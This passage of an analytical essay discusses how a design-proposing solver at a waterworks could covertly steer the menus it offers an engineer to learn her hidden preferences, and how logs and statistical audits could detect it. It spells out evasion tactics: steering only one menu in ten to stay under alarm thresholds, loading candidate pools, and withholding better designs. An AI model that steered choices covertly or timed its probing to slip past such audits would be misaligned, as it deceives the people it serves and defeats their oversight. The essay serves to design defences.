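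Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people who played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire game on a grid of 100 forest tiles. Each turn, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, and fire could spread from the others to their neighbours. An AI agent trained to play the game by itself scored every burning tile. The players could then choose only from the tiles the system put on the menu.

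The system rescaled the agent's scores so that the best tile scored 1 and the worst 0. It gave every tile except the best a small random boost, then offered the player all the tiles within ε of the top score. With ε = 0, the menu usually held only the agent's top-scoring tile, and with ε = 1 it held every burning tile. If five tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.6 and 0, and the boost is negligible, ε = 0.1 puts the first three on the menu.

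Players did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. On a measure that penalised every tile that caught fire, they did 29.65% better than people who chose from all the burning tiles and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. At a given ε, the menu shrinks to a single tile when the agent rates one tile clearly above the rest and grows when it rates several about equally, a flexibility that a flat cap of three or five would lose.

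The agent chose these menus using its own ranking, so the benefit came from the control over selection that the waterworks wants to limit. Straitouri and colleagues didn't test random menus of the same size, but these would often have left out the best tiles, so the result doesn't support small menus in general. The agent also trained without people and didn't learn from the players' picks, which suggests that a solver can compose useful menus without such feedback. The waterworks could let a solver rank its pumps by measured performance without showing it the engineer's choices.

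The gain at the waterworks would probably be smaller than in the game. In the game, the players and the agent had the same goal, so a tile with a low score was usually a bad choice for both. But the engineer has preferences that the solver doesn't know, and a narrow menu may leave out the pump she would prefer. Straitouri and colleagues also caution that they tested only one toy task.

People sometimes favour short menus because too many options might discourage or dissatisfy the chooser, an effect known as *choice overload*. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, though the results varied widely between studies. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) found a significant overall effect after accounting for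 the conditions that make overload more or less likely. The two results are compatible if long menus hurt some choosers and help others. People who know the options well and have clear preferences seem to suffer less, and this likely includes an engineer who buys twenty pumps a year. She would probably gain little from the shorter menu itself, so the waterworks should count any good pumps that the cap removes as a loss.

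## Logging menus and testing the log for steering

All of the limits above can fail without anyone noticing. A solver can bias its pool of candidates or leave out a design that would spoil an experiment, and the engineer will still see two reasonable pumps. A log doesn't prevent this, but an auditor can use it to detect the steering and perhaps cut the solver off before it has learned much.

### What the log has to hold

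The waterworks' own software should write the log, because a solver that writes it can leave things out. Each site needs seven entries.

| Entry | What an auditor would miss without it |
|---|---|
| every design in the pool | good designs left off the menu |
| the presentation rule and the random number used | a menu that didn't follow the rule |
| the order of the designs | a favourite that always comes first |
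| the time of each step | a pool changed after the draw, or a pick whose delay gave something away |
| the text and prices beside each design | experiments with sales arguments or quotes |
| the pick or rejection | what earlier menus had already revealed |
| everything sent back to the solver | how much the solver can have learned |

A log of menus alone can't show what the solver left out. Suppose a menu offers pump A, with a cost of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, and pump B, with a cost of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.8. The threshold between them is w = 0.5, and the trade-off looks fair. Now suppose the pool also held pump C, which is as reliable as B and costs only 0.3. Showing B instead of C doesn't help the engineer, but it lets the solver test whether w is above 0.5. A menu of A and C wouldn't, because the threshold between them is 0.2. An auditor can see this tactic, which de la Chica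 Rodriguez and Vera Díaz call selection by negation, only if the log includes C.

A log of the pool has a similar gap, since it can't include designs that the solver's search never visited or that the solver found but withheld. The waterworks could have a second, independent solver work on a few sites each year and check whether it finds good designs that the first one missed.

### Counting unsettled menus

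A steering solver keeps showing the engineer menus where her earlier picks don't yet determine which pump she will choose. Such menus are *unsettled*, and all others are *settled*. For example, if she makes no errors and her picks so far place w between 0.5 and 0.75, a menu with a threshold of 0.3 is settled and one with a threshold of 0.6 is unsettled.

With independent random thresholds, most menus soon become settled. After n menus, the range still in doubt has an average width of 2/(n + 2), which is also the chance that the next threshold falls inside it. The first menu is always unsettled, the second is unsettled two times in three, and the twentieth about one time in ten. The expected number among the first 20 is therefore

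2/2 + 2/3 + 2/4 + … + 2/21 ≈ 5.3.

A halving solver produces 20 unsettled menus out of 20. If w is equally likely to be anywhere, whether one menu is unsettled doesn't affect the odds for the next, so the chance that random thresholds would do the same is the product of these fractions.

| Menus so far | Unsettled menus expected by chance | Chance that all are unsettled | Width left by a halving solver |
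|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1 in 3 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1 in 22 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 1 in 315 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1 in 39,000 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 1 in 49 trillion | 0.000001 |

The test doesn't produce strong evidence of steering until the seventh menu, and by then the solver has already found w to within 0.01.

An auditor who checks once a year could raise an alarm at ten or more unsettled menus out of 20, which random thresholds produce in about one year in a hundred. But a solver could use seven menus to halve the range for w seven times, then leave the other thirteen to chance. It would end the year with about seven unsettled menus, and random thresholds produce at least that many in 23% of years. The auditor should therefore also check how narrow a range the picks leave for w, because random menus very rarely narrow it to a width of 0.01 in a year.

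If the waterworks draws menus with a sealed random number, the auditor can repeat the draw to check that each menu followed the rule. The count of unsettled menus still helps find loaded pools. A solver that filled every pool with two pumps, copied in equal numbers, would average 10.7 unsettled menus a year and set off the alarm in about seven years out of ten.

To run either check, the auditor has to work out what the picks reveal about w, which is goal reconstruction. The auditor's notes are therefore as sensitive as the choice record, and the solver must not see them.

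### Engineers who err and goals with many weights

When the engineer sometimes errs, no menu is completely settled. The auditor can instead measure how much information each menu was expected to give and compare it with other menus from the same pool:

1. List many possible goals and weight each by how well it fits the picks so far, as a solver would.
2. For the menu the engineer saw, calculate the expected information, which is the entropy of her pick minus the average entropy that would remain if her goal were known.
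3. Draw a thousand random menus from the same pool and calculate the same figure for each.
4. Record the share of random menus that were less informative than the real one.

Suppose the picks so far leave two equally likely values for w, 0.55 and 0.65, and the slope s is 20. A menu with a threshold of 0.6 is expected to give 0.16 bits, because the engineer picks the sturdier pump 27% of the time if w is 0.55 and 73% of the time if it is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.4, she picks it 95% of the time if w is 0.55 and 99% of the time if it is 0.65, so the menu is expected to give only 0.013 bits.

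If the real menus are also random draws, the shares recorded in step 4 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average over 20 menus then exceeds 0.65 only about 1% of the time, while a steering solver's average is close to 1. The method also works for goals with many weights, since each goal on the list can have as many as needed.

The auditor's list of attributes has to include the one the solver is studying. If the solver is testing how much the engineer dislikes noise and the auditor tracks only cost and reliability, the test menus will look random.

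The comparison also misses loaded pools. If every pair in the pool has the same threshold, the menu the engineer saw looks no more suspicious than the random ones. The auditor can catch a loaded pool by also drawing comparison menus from an independent solver's pool.

### Honest solvers that look guilty

A solver designed only to show the engineer good pumps can produce much the same log as one designed to learn her preferences. Suppose the solver has narrowed w to between 0.5 and 0.7 and can put two pumps on the menu. Its best menu has one pump that suits an engineer with w = 0.55 and another that suits one with w = 0.65, because she will then like at least one of them. The threshold between these pumps is probably close to 0.6, where a halving solver would have put it.

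This overlap is well known in research on learning preferences. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a method that suggests ways for people to change the outcome of an automated decision. The method builds each menu according to how much the person is expected to value the option they pick. The paper notes that this criterion is closely related to the expected value of the information in the pick.

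The auditor can look for menus that gave the engineer worse options than necessary. An honest solver has no reason to leave out a pump that is better for every value of w still in doubt, as when pump B took the place of pump C. But if the pool is large, a steering solver can usually find a pair that is both good and informative, and the auditor could not detect the steering from the log. An honest solver that stores the picks also eventually learns w, so the waterworks should base its alarm on how much the record reveals about w, not on whether the solver seems to be steering.

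*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines the value of a question as how much the answer is expected to improve the best recommendation, and suggests using this value to decide when to stop asking. If designs vary smoothly, the loss from misjudging w is proportional to the square of the error. Each halving of the error then improves the pumps by only a quarter as much as the one before, although it reveals just as many bits. The waterworks can therefore stop reporting picks to the solver after three or four close contests, with little loss to the engineer.

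### Steering one menu in ten

A solver can avoid detection by steering rarely. After 19 random menus, one steered menu halves the remaining range, which would otherwise take 21 more random menus. The table assumes that the engineer makes no errors and that all the other menus are random.

| Steered menus | Menus needed to find w to within 0.01 | Time | Unsettled menus by then | Expected if no menus were steered |
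|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 7 | 4 months | 7 | 3.4 |
| one in ten | 40 | 2 years | 9.0 | 6.6 |
| one in twenty | 60 | 3 years | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| none | 198 | 10 years | 9.7 | 9.7 |

One steered menu a year is enough to cut ten years to three. Steering at this rate adds 1.8 unsettled menus, less than the ordinary variation of about 2.2.

The auditor can do somewhat better by giving more weight to late unsettled menus. When the solver steers one menu in ten, the range before the fortieth menu is only about 0.014 wide, and a random threshold would fall inside it about once in 70 menus. Chance alone should produce about 0.45 unsettled menus on average during the second year, because the range is so narrow, and the solver's two steered menus bring the count to at least two. But chance alone would produce two or more about 8% of the time, so this count is weak evidence for accusing a solver. Taking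 the choice of menu away from the solver is safer, because it can then steer only through the pool.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

A log alone has a slow-down factor of one, because the solver learns just as fast if nobody acts on the results. With one review a year, a halving solver finds w long before anyone checks. To slow the solver, the waterworks would have to check each pick before reporting it to the solver and withhold any that would exceed the leakage budget.

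Statistical databases face the same problem. They answer questions about groups, such as the sum of several salaries, but must not reveal any one person's figure. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Query Auditing*, based partly on a 2005 paper by Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, distinguish *offline* auditing, which looks for disclosures after the fact, from *online* auditing, which checks each question before answering it. Online auditing can prevent a disclosure, but refusing to answer may also reveal information.

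In one of Shmatikov's examples, someone asks for the sum of three secret numbers and learns that it is 15. They then ask for the largest, and the auditor refuses to answer. The answer would have given away the numbers only if the largest was 5, since all three would then have to be 5. The refusal therefore reveals that all three numbers are 5.

In another example, the secret numbers lie between 0 and 100, and nobody may learn any of them to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two, which means both are at most 1 or both are at least 99. The sum of the second and third is 50, so the second can't be 99 or more. The first two numbers are therefore between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

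Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim's solution is called *simulatable auditing*. The auditor uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers to decide whether to refuse, without looking at the secret data. The person asking could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing new about the data.

Suppose the waterworks wants the solver's range for w to stay at least 0.1 wide, and the solver knows that w lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The next menu has a threshold of 0.55. If the engineer picks the cheaper pump, the range shrinks to a width of 0.05, which is too narrow, but if she picks the sturdier one, it shrinks only to 0.15. An auditor who withholds her pick only when it is the cheaper pump reveals to the solver, by withholding it, that w is below 0.55.

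A simulatable auditor withholds the report whenever either pick would leave too narrow a range. It therefore withholds some harmless reports, including the one for an engineer with w = 0.62. The auditor must also ignore picks it withheld earlier, because the solver doesn't know them and couldn't predict a decision based on them. The engineer gets her pump whether or not the auditor withholds the report.

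*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) instead describes an auditor that works out what each refusal reveals and takes this into account when judging later questions. That may allow more answers, but at the waterworks every refusal would then use up part of the leakage budget.

### What a log costs and who else wants it

Video and shopping apps keep the closest real equivalent to a menu log, because they score many candidates for each one they show. *RecFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides 37 days of records from a video app that narrows about 8,000 candidates to six in several stages. For each video, the log includes the time, the stages it reached, its position in the later rankings and how the user responded. It contains 1.92 billion records for 38 million videos watched, or about 50 per video watched. It includes only samples of the videos filtered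 out early, because storing all of them would have taken too much space.

*From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the shopping platform Taobao that keeps up to 200 of the highest-scoring unshown candidates per session. Fan, Meng and colleagues considered it infeasible to keep every unshown candidate because the platform scores hundreds per request. The system increased total storage by 0.46%. It is a poor model for an audit because a solver could keep a design out of the log by giving it a low score. A random sample of the rejected candidates, which Li and colleagues took at the early stages, is harder to manipulate.

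The waterworks can keep everything, because twenty pools of 300 one-megabyte designs take up only six gigabytes a year, and a computer can run the tests quickly. Reviewing alarms takes much more work on a large platform. If Li and colleagues' app tested each of its 42,472 recorded users with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly flag about 425 of them. At an hour per case, one reviewer would need more than ten weeks to check them all.

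Both apps also show how a log can be fed back into the system it describes. Taobao's system stores unshown candidates so that it can recommend them later, and users discovered 3.47% more new product categories as a result. Li and colleagues report that some algorithms they built using such records are already in use and have improved results. Developers at the waterworks would be tempted to train the solver on its log, because the log is the best available data for teaching it to please the engineer. That training would also give the solver the picks that the auditor withheld.

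*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks. The waterworks can reduce these risks by storing the picks separately from the pools, denying the solver access to both, and keeping them out of training data. Deleting the picks and keeping only the auditor's estimate of w doesn't help, because that estimate is the information that must be kept from the solver.

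### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require AI systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 19, on the same site, requires companies that provide these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

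Organisations that use the systems have the same six-month duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, and must also monitor them. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law. It left Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. Systems on the market before the relevant start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. The 2030 deadline might apply to a town's waterworks.

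The pump solver may not count as high-risk. A system can qualify by being a safety component, but the 2026 regulation excludes systems used only for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

Even for a high-risk system, the EU AI Act doesn't clearly require a log that could reveal steering. Article 12 lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, where they include the times of each use and the people who verified the results. For other systems, aai-institute's *record keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A company might therefore comply even if its log leaves out the candidate pool.

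The six-month minimum is also short for this purpose, because it covers only about ten menus at the waterworks. That is enough to detect a solver that halves the range in every menu, but far too few to detect one that steers once a year.
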